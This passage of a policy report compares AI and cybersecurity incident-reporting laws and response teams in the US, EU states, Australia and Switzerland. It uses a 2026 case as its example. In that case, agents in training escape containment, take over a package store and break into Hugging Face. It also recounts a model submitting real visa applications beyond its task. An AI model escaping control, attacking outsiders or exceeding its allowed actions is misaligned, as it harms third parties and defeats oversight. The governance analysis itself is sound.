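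US federal law imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior as of September 2026, CNA reported. A company that discovered something alarming in a test might not have to report it unless the event also exposed personal data, affected investors or met some other specific trigger. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran, would create a federal reporting duty. Moran's announcement, published by the Gladewater Mirror, lists reportable events: attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and signs that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

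The executive branch moved faster than Congress. In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Although the announcement said "must," it was not a statute, and the reporting process did not yet exist.

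On October 16 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company. In one example that fits, an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

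The agencies ask companies to notify affected parties, meet any legal reporting duties and then share further details, including near misses, with NIST and the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts adopt that benchmark, a company could have to pay damages for ignoring the guidance, even though no agency can enforce it.

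| Measure | Recipient | Who is covered | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; fines apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
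| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Same as the AI Act | Companies that sign it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Developers of models that Commerce designates | 7 days after discovery | None in the sponsor's announcement |
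| October 2026 federal practices | Affected parties, NIST, NSA | Companies training or testing AI agents | None fixed | None |

Every compulsory report in the table goes to a government office. The Frontier Model Forum has no right to see the reports its members file with California or EU authorities, and neither would SAFE. An agency might choose to share the lessons, but these laws don't let an industry body require it to.

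The EU ranks well above the others on the scale. The AI Office can demand information and access to models, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine one that refuses. California's emergency services office mainly receives reports, and the state attorney general has to go to court for a penalty. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the companies it targets. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any larger one.

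### What GovAI would add

GovAI observed in September that the public had learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends a wider reporting duty that would cover many events SB 53's narrow definition leaves out.

Other recommendations need stronger powers. GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which someone must have the authority to open. It would also specify what data developers must preserve, since evidence could otherwise be gone by the time an inspector arrives months later. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. That comes close to a power to order action, although GovAI would let developers choose the remedy at first.

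GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face detected an intruder in July but could not tell whose model it was. If victims must report attacks but cannot trace them, an agency may learn that an attack occurred but not which developer to question.

Ortega's earlier proposal covers only AI systems already released to the public, a gap that GovAI's proposal would fill. Even with a 24-hour deadline and a strong investigator, a scheme with that limit could have missed much of the Hugging Face case, which began in an evaluation.

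### The Hugging Face breach under each power

Official recognition of an incident body would have changed little, because reporting to it would still have been optional. When OpenAI's responders found the compromised package store on July 5, they could have called the recognized body or told only the software's maker.

The information a reporting duty would have obtained depends mainly on its trigger. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20 and disclosed it the next day, so if the duty covered harm to outsiders, most deadlines would have fallen after the breach was public. A duty to report unauthorized access to the developer's own systems would have started on July 5, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

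| Time allowed | Report due if the clock starts July 5 | Report due if it starts July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours (CERT-In) | July 5 or 6 | July 20 or 21 |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | July 8 | July 23 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breaches) | July 10 | July 25 |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | July 12 | July 27 |
| 15 days (SB 53) | July 20 | August 4 |

The table counts each law's deadline from the same two dates, regardless of how that law defines an incident. Counted from the earlier date, a seven-day deadline would have expired one day after agents entered Hugging Face's servers. CERT-In's general list might also have covered the July 5 event more reliably than an AI-specific law, because it includes unauthorized access no matter who is responsible. Under a law about AI misbehavior, OpenAI could have waited to report the event until it was sure that an agent had caused it.

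A duty to report near misses would have required a report even earlier. An OpenAI team noticed around May 26 that agents in training had reached the internet. Even with a 15-day deadline, the company would have had to notify the authorities by about June 10, a month before the attack. The report would have described a containment failure but could not have named Hugging Face as a future victim.

A power to demand information would have been most useful after July 16, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An agency could have ordered the major developers that day to search their logs for contact with Hugging Face. OpenAI found the connection four days later, while looking into something else. An order might have saved most of that time if the logs were searchable and the agency suspected an AI developer.

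Investigators with a right of entry could have answered questions that remain open, though they would have arrived too late to prevent the attack unless an earlier report had brought them in. They could have started with the failed escape attempt of May 8, which fell outside METR's review period, and tested the company's planned repairs. Under a rule like CERT-In's, which requires 180 days of logs, the company would have had to keep that day's records until early November.

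Only an order could have directly stopped the sequence. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back online the next day. To keep the tests suspended, a body would have needed a report within hours, engineers able to judge it over two days, and the confidence to overrule a company that believed it had fixed the problem. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have been too long, because the report could have arrived on July 8, after the tests had resumed. The body would also have had to accept that some of its orders would halt safe work.

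A penalty would have come months afterward. It would mainly have affected the decisions of May and early July, if OpenAI's staff had known that silence could be penalized. SB 53 set no penalty for silence, because it did not require a report of what they had seen.

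## Existing response teams named in law: Poland, Austria and the Czech Republic

Unlike CERT-In, which belonged to the government from the start, the national response teams of Poland, Austria and the Czech Republic developed outside the ministries, at the organizations that run the .pl, .at and .cz internet domains. They later took on a public role through designation, a legal act that names an existing organization to perform a public function.

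A designated organization keeps its staff, owners and legal form. It gains official tasks and sometimes public money to pay for them.

EU law requires every member state to have at least one response team. The first directive, NIS, dates from 2016, and its 2022 replacement, NIS2, covers far more companies. A directive sets goals and leaves each country to write its own law. Poland, Austria and the Czech Republic chose different legal instruments for much the same purpose.

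### Poland: a team named in the act

NASK, a state research institute, began in 1991 as a Warsaw University group that coordinated academic networks. According to NASK's timeline, it took charge of the .pl domain in 1992, became an independent research center in 1993 and set up Poland's first response team, CERT Polska, in 1996. CERT Polska joined FIRST, the international forum of response teams, in 1998, according to its *About us* page.

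CERT Polska had been handling incidents for 22 years when parliament passed the Act on the National Cybersecurity System in July 2018. The current text, in Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa o krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa* (2018), names the operators of three national teams: the defense minister, the head of the Internal Security Agency and NASK. CERT Polska carries out the role of NASK's team, which the Act calls CSIRT NASK. Because the Act's definitions name NASK, a minister who wanted a different operator would have to ask parliament to change the law.

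The state funds CSIRT NASK through an annual grant from the digital ministry's budget, and the minister can add money for equipment. The Act also caps the extra spending it causes in that part of the budget at 6.45 million złoty in 2018 and 91.4 million (a little over €20 million) in 2026. The cap covers more than CSIRT NASK, but its rise gives some idea of how quickly the cost of such a system can grow.

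In return, NASK's team must coordinate the response to incidents at most companies, local governments and research institutes, warn others who may be at risk and analyze malicious software. Parliament has also given it jobs with little connection to corporate incidents, such as a hotline for child sexual abuse material, monitoring of fraudulent text messages and a website where people can check whether their personal data has leaked. Staff must show that they have no convictions for offenses against the protection of information, and the team must keep what it learns confidential.

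"Key" and "important" entities, which are mostly medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, must report serious incidents. They send an early warning within 24 hours of detecting the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. These reports go first to a response team for the organization's sector, which has eight hours to pass them to the national team. An incident counts as serious if it could cause severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so. Reports of near misses remain voluntary, as do reports from anyone outside the covered sectors, which CSIRT NASK may decline to examine if they would overburden it.

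The Act also lets covered companies, their suppliers, the response teams and associations of covered companies sign voluntary agreements to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The sender decides how far a recipient may pass the information on, and the parties split the costs equally unless they agree otherwise. An association of AI developers could operate under a similar clause without any power over its members.

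CSIRT NASK can itself require a covered company to provide the technical information the team needs to analyze an incident or coordinate the response. It can also ask for trade secrets where its tasks require them. Domain registries and the firms that sell domain names have 72 hours to answer the team's requests for registration data connected with a serious incident.

The team may also test software and devices for vulnerabilities that could affect public safety or national security. It may break a product's protections and reconstruct its source code without the owner's permission, and any contract term that forbids this is void. But it must work in a test environment and must not disrupt the services of covered companies. If the manufacturer refuses to supply documentation, the team cannot fine it but informs the digital minister, who can impose a fine of 50,000 złoty (about €12,000).

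Poland missed the October 2024 deadline for implementing NIS2 by well over a year. The amending act, dated January 23, 2026, appeared in the official journal on March 2 (Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa oraz niektórych innych ustaw* (2026)). It extended the law to more organizations, including those in food, chemicals, waste and postal services.

President Karol Nawrocki signed the amendment but referred parts of it to the Constitutional Tribunal, according to Clifford Chance's *Delayed Implementation of the NIS2 Directive* (2026). The firm lists provisions on fines, emergency security orders and the exclusion of high-risk suppliers, which would lapse if the Tribunal found them unconstitutional. All three are coercive powers, and the list does not include the role of the response teams.

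### Austria: a registry's subsidiary with official status

The Austrian team, CERT.at, dates from 2008 and describes itself as a joint initiative of the domain registry nic.at and the Federal Chancellery. Its operating company, CERT.at GmbH, is a subsidiary of nic.at (CERT.at's *Imprint*). The registry belongs to a foundation whose articles of incorporation include promoting the internet in Austria, and nic.at's *10 years CERT.at* (2018) presents the team as an independent information hub that serves this goal.

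The private registry, nic.at, and the state were working together long before any law required it. The Chancellery set up a response team for government networks in 2008 in close cooperation with CERT.at. According to GovCERT Austria's *RFC 2350*, a standard document in which response teams describe themselves, nic.at's technical manager also manages the government team, while a Chancellery official sets its strategy. CERT.at supplies resources for handling incidents in government networks.

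Austria's Network and Information System Security Act (NISG) took effect in late 2018 and, according to nic.at, made CERT.at the official national response team. Under the 2018 law, operators of essential services reported security incidents to the response team responsible for them, which forwarded the reports to the Interior Ministry.

By its own account, CERT.at coordinates and advises, and it normally gives no direct help to individual users. In an example from its *Scope*, someone reports that a website is spreading malicious software and asks the team to have it cleaned up. CERT.at passes the message to the domain's owner and the company hosting the site, and they fix the problem.

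Austria has since passed a successor law, the NISG 2026, to implement NIS2. CERT.at's website now has a section on the law, still presents CERT.at as the national team, and accepts reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. The government team, however, has moved from the Chancellery to the Interior Ministry, according to TF-CSIRT's *GovCERT Austria*.

### The Czech Republic: a public role by contract

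The Czech team, CSIRT.CZ, also dates from 2008. *CSIRT.CZ*, its entry in Trusted Introducer's directory of response teams, gives the team's founding date as April 3 of that year and its host as CZ.NIC, the .cz registry. CZ.NIC is an association of companies and other legal entities. In its charter, CSIRT.CZ (2018) traced its authority to the association and to a public agreement with the National Security Authority, a government agency.

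Czech law defines the role of a "National CERT" without naming the organization that must fill it. The cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, can fill the role by signing a public-law contract, which is governed by administrative law instead of ordinary commercial law. The country's earlier cybersecurity act, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces in English, already used such a contract and required the operator to perform most of its tasks free of charge and bear the necessary costs.

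The Czech law implementing NIS2, Act 264/2025, kept this model. On April 20, 2026, NÚKIB opened a competition for the contract and gave applicants 30 days to apply (NÚKIB, *Vyhlášení řízení o výběru žádosti o uzavření veřejnoprávní smlouvy*, 2026). CZ.NIC's *Výroční zpráva 2025*, the registry's annual report, still describes CSIRT.CZ as the National CERT, but under these rules an incumbent can lose the role to a better applicant, and the winner can decline to sign the contract.

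The criteria favor organizations that already do the work. NÚKIB asks about technical equipment, tools for analyzing malicious software, secure communications, experience of handling incidents, years of activity in the field and standing among other response teams. The operator must act impartially and, without payment, receive, record and evaluate reports and take part in international networks. The list of unpaid tasks does not include helping companies through an incident or searching for vulnerabilities.

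The new act places either heavier or lighter obligations on regulated companies. The National CERT is the contact point for companies with lighter obligations, and NÚKIB handles the most important services. CZ.NIC tells companies that are legally required to report to use a special form, separate from the address where anyone can report abuse. The National CERT's tasks involve receiving, assessing and passing on information and giving advice, but not compelling a company to answer or repair anything.

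The choice of legal instrument mainly affects how easily the designated body can be replaced. NASK keeps its role until parliament changes the act, even if another institute could do the job better. A Czech operator has to compete for its contract, which lets the agency replace a weak team but may discourage an operator from investing in equipment it might not be able to keep using.

### Why NIS2 separates help from punishment

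NIS2 divides the work between response teams and "competent authorities". Response teams receive incident reports, issue warnings, help victims and coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Competent authorities check whether companies obey the law, inspect them and impose fines. In Poland the competent authority is usually the minister for the sector, though the financial regulator handles banks.

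A response team doesn't need punitive powers to coordinate the disclosure of product flaws. Anyone who finds a flaw in a product can report it to CSIRT NASK, anonymously if they wish. The team works out which manufacturers the flaw may affect and tells them. If necessary, it mediates between the finder and the manufacturers over whether the flaw is real and when to publish it. Both sides have a reason to cooperate, because the finder wants the flaw fixed and the manufacturer wants time to fix it.

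The case for the division is that companies will tell a helper less if it can also punish them. A company that has just discovered a break-in needs advice before it knows whether it was at fault, and a useful account of the incident includes the embarrassing parts. In OpenAI's case, those would have included the June 27 alert, after which staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. Other developers could have learned a great deal from that decision, but a lawyer would hesitate to volunteer it to an agency that sets fines. The lawyer might hold the report for review, and everyone else would get a later, less detailed warning.

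In practice, the division does more to separate the two functions than to keep companies' reports from the government. NIS2 allows a country to place its response team inside a competent authority. Polish companies report first to a sector team that the competent authority must provide and may run from its own office. The reports travel through a computer system that also supports the authority's oversight work. The Czech National CERT has to pass details of reported incidents to NÚKIB, and CERT.at had to forward reports to the Interior Ministry.

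Polish law also discourages companies from staying silent. Failing to report a serious incident counts as a serious violation, and when setting a fine, the authority considers how well the company cooperated. A limited-use rule, barring the authority from penalizing a company based on its own report, would address the lawyer's worry more directly than a separate office does.

The division also causes delays. Suppose CSIRT NASK finds that a company has left open a flaw that could lead to a serious incident. It cannot order a repair itself, so it has to ask the competent authority, which then tells the company to fix the flaw by a deadline. If the company resists, the authority normally has to set out its preliminary findings and allow up to seven days for a reply before taking stronger measures, although it can skip this step when the delay would hinder urgent action. As a last resort, it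 can suspend a key entity's business for renewable periods of up to 14 days. But if the company has challenged the underlying order in court, the suspension has to wait until the court rules, which it has a month to do.

In the two days before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July, a response team would have had to persuade a second institution to act, whereas an agency with both institutions' roles could have acted itself.

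The Polish Act offers a partial remedy by allowing the digital minister to delegate the oversight of key public bodies to CSIRT NASK, except for issuing formal decisions. This gives the authority the experienced engineers it needs. But the team that helps a public office recover from an attack could later be checking whether that office had obeyed the law, which separating the two roles is supposed to prevent.

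### What designation delivered

Designation itself gave the response teams official recognition, but none of the other five kinds of power that an incident body can hold. Separate provisions required companies to report incidents to the teams. The Polish Act details what designation and the reporting provisions each do, and shows how much they differ.

| Power | CSIRT NASK | Competent authority |
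|---|---|---|
| Official recognition | Named in the Act | Named in the Act |
| Reporting duty | Receives serious incident reports through the sector teams | Provides the sector teams |
| Demand for information | Technical details of incidents; documentation for products under test | Any data it needs for oversight, with at least seven days to reply |
| Inspection | None of its own, apart from testing products | Entry to premises, access to documents, examination of systems |
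| Orders | Can ask the authority to require a repair | Can require repairs, order an outside audit or make a company publicize an incident |
| Penalties | None | For key entities, normally up to €10 million or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher |

CSIRT NASK has a narrow power to demand information, and it relies on a minister to fine a manufacturer that doesn't cooperate. The Austrian and Czech teams gained recognition and received reports that companies had to file. Designating a voluntary AI body in the same way would establish where developers send their reports, but would not by itself require them to report.

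### How far the teams resemble an industry body

The three teams already provided a working service before the law recognized them. The Frontier Model Forum has run an information exchange since 2025, but it does not respond to emergencies and would score poorly on criteria like NÚKIB's. A government that designated it would have to pay for a new service or persuade the Forum's members to build one.

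NASK, a state institute funded partly by public grants, resembles the Forum least. CERT.at is closer because a private company runs it, although a foundation with a public purpose ultimately owns that company. CSIRT.CZ is the closest match. Its host is a private membership association that has had to cover most of the costs itself, much as AI developers would if they paid for a designated Forum through their dues.

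Even so, most of the hospitals, factories and power companies that report to these teams do not help run them. A domain registry does not compete with hospitals and gains no commercial advantage from learning how someone broke into one. The Forum's members, however, are one another's main competitors, and they would both submit the reports and govern the body that received them.

Poland has one case of this overlap. The Act treats the registry of a national domain as a key entity, so NASK, which runs the .pl registry, has to report serious incidents there. The report would go to the sector team and then to CSIRT NASK, which is part of the same institute. But NASK is only one of a great many reporting organizations, and the sector team sees its report first, whereas every member of a designated Forum would report to an organization it helps to govern.

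## Response functions taken over by government: the United States, Australia and Switzerland

In Poland, Austria and the Czech Republic, the organization that built the response team still runs it. In the United States, Australia and Switzerland, by contrast, a university team or a voluntary partnership showed that incident response was useful, and a government agency then took it over. The legislature later gave government bodies power over companies. The original members did not have to agree to this, because their arrangements with one another stayed voluntary.

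This route has been slow in all three countries. Australian operators of critical infrastructure first had to report incidents 29 years after the country's first team opened, and Swiss operators just over 20 years after their partnership began. The equivalent American duty is still not in force, 38 years after the first American team opened.

### The United States: a university team and its federal successor

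The first response team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, grew out of the Morris worm of November 1988. The worm disrupted more than 6,000 machines, whose operators had no formal way to coordinate repairs, according to *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026), a white paper by AusCERT, Australia's oldest response team. The center could publish a warning or press a software company for a fix, but companies were free to ignore it.

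In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security announced its own national team, US-CERT. According to eWeek's *DHS Revs Cyber Initiatives*, it would be the central point for security information entering and leaving the government during events such as that summer's Blaster worm. Robert Liscouski, an assistant secretary, predicted that it would become the "dominant CERT". Government Executive's *Government unveils computer emergency response team* (2003) reports that he wanted the government to detect and respond to worms and viruses within 30 minutes by the end of 2004.

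The department nevertheless started US-CERT as a partnership with CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center it planned to overtake. Security companies would join later, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Announces Partnership with Carnegie Mellon's CERT*. In 2004 US-CERT described itself as the team with national responsibility and said it worked jointly with CERT/CC. CERT/CC was no longer the lead team, but it kept its staff and much of its technical work.

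US-CERT could not make a private company report anything either. eWeek found that officials were wary of measures that looked like government standard-setting, and the government relied on cooperation for years afterward. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the department, and US-CERT became part of it. CISA retired the US-CERT name in February 2023. CERT/CC, which US-CERT was supposed to replace, is still at Carnegie Mellon, where it studies software flaws and works with manufacturers to fix them.

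### The 2021 subpoena power

CISA's first power to compel private companies solved a narrow problem. Its analysts sometimes find a vulnerable machine on the internet, such as a controller at a water utility, but can see only its network address. The internet provider knows which customer uses that address, but a federal privacy law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, generally forbids the provider from telling the government without a subpoena or similar legal order, so CISA could not warn the customer.

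By 2019 the agency was asking Congress for subpoena power. Its director, Chris Krebs, promised to use subpoenas only to contact vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Why CISA wants subpoena authority to probe cyber risks* (2019). Another official, Jeanette Manfra, tried to ease privacy concerns by pointing out that many agencies already issued administrative subpoenas, which differ from criminal ones. An administrative subpoena comes from an agency instead of a judge or grand jury. Congress granted the power in January 2021, and CISA issued its first two subpoenas that spring, CyberScoop reported.

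The statute, in the U.S. Code, sets tight limits:

- CISA must have found a specific flaw in an internet-connected system, have reason to believe that it affects equipment related to critical infrastructure, and be unable to identify the owner. Phones, home computers and home routers do not qualify.
- A subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems. It can ask only for a customer's name, address, subscriber number or network address, and the length and type of service.
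- CISA must coordinate the subpoena with the Justice Department, including the FBI, to avoid disrupting a criminal investigation.
- Within seven days of learning who the owner is, CISA must tell the owner about the subpoena and the flaw.
- CISA must destroy information unrelated to critical infrastructure as soon as it has notified the owner. It normally has six months to destroy personal information.
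- Other federal agencies may receive the information only for a cybersecurity purpose or to enforce the subpoena.

If the provider refuses to answer, CISA can ask the attorney general to take it to court. But the agency's notice to the owner of the vulnerable machine must explain that a response is voluntary, as *Subpoena Process* confirms. CISA's procedures also cannot require the owner to repair anything.

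The first two annual reports show how far this limited power went. The 2021 figures come from CISA (2023), and the 2022 figures come from CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023).

| Year | Subpoenas issued | Devices they covered | Owners notified | Devices of notified owners | Apparently fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 47 | 221 | 67 | 155 | 103 (66%) |
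| 2022 | 122 | 544 | 177 | 423 | 116 (27%) |

The 2022 count of notified owners includes 15 whom CISA contacted while following up the previous year's work. The agency checked for repairs by searching for the devices again on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment. A device can disappear from Shodan without being repaired, so the figures in the last column are estimates.

Subpoenas worked well for finding owners. By the end of 2022, providers had yet to answer about only 52 of that year's 544 devices. But 118 turned out to be decoys that security researchers and companies had set up to attract attackers, or equipment outside critical infrastructure, which shows how easily an agency looking from outside can misjudge what it has found.

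Getting owners to respond was harder. In 2022, 109 of the 177 never replied. Some owners seem to have fixed their devices without telling CISA. In 2021 only two reported a fix, but the later scans suggested that 38 had fixed every affected device. CISA moved the job of contacting owners to its regional offices in September 2022 and reported much better responses the next year. It also wrote in *2023 Year In Review* that it had "identified and drove mitigation of over 690 vulnerable devices". That total cannot be compared directly with the earlier repair rates because it leaves out the devices that were not fixed.

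An AI agency could use a power similar to CISA's subpoena power to identify the company behind an attacking agent, which Hugging Face could not do in July 2026. CISA's own power would not have helped, because it identifies the owners of vulnerable equipment, not the source of an attack. The AI agency would need the power to ask a cloud provider who had rented the servers an agent was using. That would raise greater privacy concerns than warning a water utility about its own controller.

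### CIRCIA: a reporting duty that is still waiting for its rule

The subpoena power helped CISA warn companies about flaws but did not require anyone to report attacks to it. Two attacks increased the pressure for a reporting requirement, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*. In the SolarWinds case, discovered in December 2020, spies used a compromised software update to enter government and corporate networks. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022.

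The act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, requires a covered company to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. The company must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too small to count as substantial. It must also preserve relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident. Congress barred CISA from shortening the 72 hours, so a rule like India's six-hour limit would need a new statute.

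A covered company may have someone else file the report, such as its law firm, its insurer or an information sharing and analysis organization (a broader category than an ISAC). Under a similar AI law, the Frontier Model Forum could file reports for its members. This would give it a practical role in mandatory reporting without any power to compel reports. A member would still be responsible if its report never arrived.

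CISA cannot go straight to court when it suspects that a company has failed to report. The U.S. Code prescribes these steps:

1. CISA asks the company for information. It needs a reason to believe that the company had a reportable incident or paid a ransom, and press reports can provide that reason.
2. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate this decision.
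3. If the company does not comply, the director may refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue in a federal district court.
4. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

Information that companies supply at the first step has the same protection as an ordinary report. Governments generally may not use information obtained solely from it to regulate or penalize the company, unless they let companies use the same report to meet a regulatory duty. Once CISA has to issue a subpoena, the director may pass the answers to a regulator or prosecutor if they suggest grounds for action. This difference gives companies' lawyers a reason to recommend answering early, which an immediate fine might not do.

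These steps take time, however. If an agency with these powers had questioned OpenAI on July 16, 2026, the day Hugging Face announced its breach, it could not have issued a subpoena until July 19, one day before OpenAI made the connection itself. The agency would also have needed a reason to suspect OpenAI in particular.

CIRCIA might also fit that breach awkwardly because it places the duty to report on the organization that experiences an incident. Hugging Face would most obviously have had to report, if the final rule covered a company of its size. OpenAI could have had a duty too, as the owner of the package store that its agents took over on July 5. But a cyber incident under CIRCIA involves someone acting "without lawful authority" (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026), and lawyers could dispute whether a company's own agents meet that test. A law for AI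 developers would need to explicitly cover the harm their systems do to others.

No company has to report under CIRCIA yet, because the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. It then set a target of May 2026, citing the volume of comments and a wish to simplify the requirements, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). A lapse in the department's funding postponed public meetings from the spring to June, when more than 1,200 people took part. CISA also missed a later target of September. It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, and the rule was still under review on November 11, MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports. National Law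 Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

Part of the difficulty is the number of companies. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry complained about the rule's broad scope, its cost and its overlap with reports other agencies already require. The act lets companies send one report instead of two, but only after CISA and the other agency agree to share what they receive.

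### Australia: AusCERT and the government's own team

Australia's first response team also came from universities. After a student in Australia gained unauthorized access to NASA systems, three Brisbane universities formed the Security Emergency Response Team in 1993. The team was renamed AusCERT on April 1, 1994, with support from the national academic network, and switched to funding from member subscriptions in the late 1990s.

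The government opened its own national team, CERT Australia, in the Attorney-General's Department in January 2010. AusCERT kept its members, but companies and foreign governments now had an official contact in Canberra. CERT Australia later became part of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which the government moved into the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, in 2018.

Amendments to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act then made reporting compulsory in 2022. An operator of an important service, such as a hospital or power system, has 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact on that service and 72 hours to report a less serious one. The amendments also let the government direct an operator's response to a serious attack as a last resort. In September and October 2022, criminals stole the personal data of millions of customers of the telephone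 company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. The Cyber Security Act 2024 went further by requiring businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours, starting May 30, 2025.

The 2024 act also created the Cyber Incident Review Board, which studies serious incidents after the immediate response to find lessons, not to assign blame. The chair first asks the organizations involved for information. If one does not provide it, the chair can require it to hand over documents, and refusal can lead to a civil penalty. This power is modest, since it does not extend to entering premises, but the Board's American counterpart, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had to rely on voluntary cooperation. The US Department of Homeland Security dismissed that board's members in January 2025.

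METR's review of the Hugging Face breach did not cover the May warnings. A similar board for AI could have improved on that review. A chair with the Australian power could have demanded the May documents if they were relevant to the breach. The Board could not have acted in time to stop the attack, and a foreign developer might dispute whether an Australian notice bound it.

A reporting duty on victims would not have revealed the Medicare breach sooner either, because the government did not know about it until September 2026.

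### What AusCERT makes of its independence

AusCERT still operates from the University of Queensland as a nonprofit, with members in 19 industries. In its January 2026 white paper, it presents the lack of government control as an advantage. Political directives and intelligence priorities do not bind the team, so companies that hesitate to call a government agency may be willing to call AusCERT. AusCERT argues that national teams can require reports, but that some companies see them as extensions of state surveillance or regulatory enforcement. That worry is understandable in Australia, where the national team now sits inside an intelligence agency.

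AusCERT also acknowledges that it has no power to compel reports, make members join emergency exercises or enforce deadlines for disclosing flaws. The paper says demand for teams with legal powers may grow as regulation becomes more formal, but it does not ask for those powers itself.

The paper states AusCERT's position as well as analysing the issue, and it has no figures on whether companies tell an independent team more than they tell the government. AusCERT's claim to be free of commercial pressure also needs some qualification, because a team funded by subscriptions has to keep its customers satisfied. AusCERT admits that this limits its ability to take on new tasks or respond to a national crisis outside its normal services. Competition has also pushed such teams into training and consulting. The Frontier Model Forum depends on far fewer and much larger members, any of which could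 seriously damage it by leaving.

AusCERT's survival nevertheless shows that a voluntary body can lose its national role and still have work. Its services now include helping members comply with data breach laws and infrastructure rules, and these requirements gave members a new reason to pay for its advice.

### Switzerland: from a closed circle to a reporting duty

Switzerland began with a voluntary partnership inside the government. MELANI, the Reporting and Analysis Centre for Information Assurance, started work in October 2004 as a joint project of the federal IT strategy unit and the domestic intelligence service. Its most important relationships were with a closed circle of critical infrastructure operators, including banks and energy companies. These operators received confidential warnings and could exchange information about attacks with MELANI and one another. Everyone else could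 submit reports and read MELANI's public advice.

The government folded MELANI into a new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2020. Parliament approved a reporting duty in September 2023, and the centre became a full federal office in January 2024. The government cited the increasing threat of cyber incidents when it announced the duty's starting date, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure mandatory from 1 April 2025* (2025). Since 1 April 2025, critical infrastructure operators have had 24 hours from discovering an attack to report it. The NCSC uses the reports to help victims and alert other operators, much as MELANI did with information its members volunteered.

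The new duty uses the voluntary system's tools. Operators can report through a form on the NCSC's information exchange platform, or by email if they lack access, and they have 14 days to complete the report, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Obligation to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure comes into force*. The duty covers nine sectors, including energy, health care, food supply and public administration. The SME Portal's *Critical infrastructure cyberattacks must be reported* says that companies must register with the platform, now called the Cyber Security Hub, to use the online form. An operator that registers to meet its legal duty therefore also gains access to the warnings others exchange there.

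Penalties took effect on October 1, 2025, after a six-month grace period. If a report is late, the NCSC first contacts the operator and then issues a formal order. A fine of up to 100,000 Swiss francs follows only if someone deliberately disobeys that order. CIRCIA also gives companies a chance to cooperate before they face punishment.

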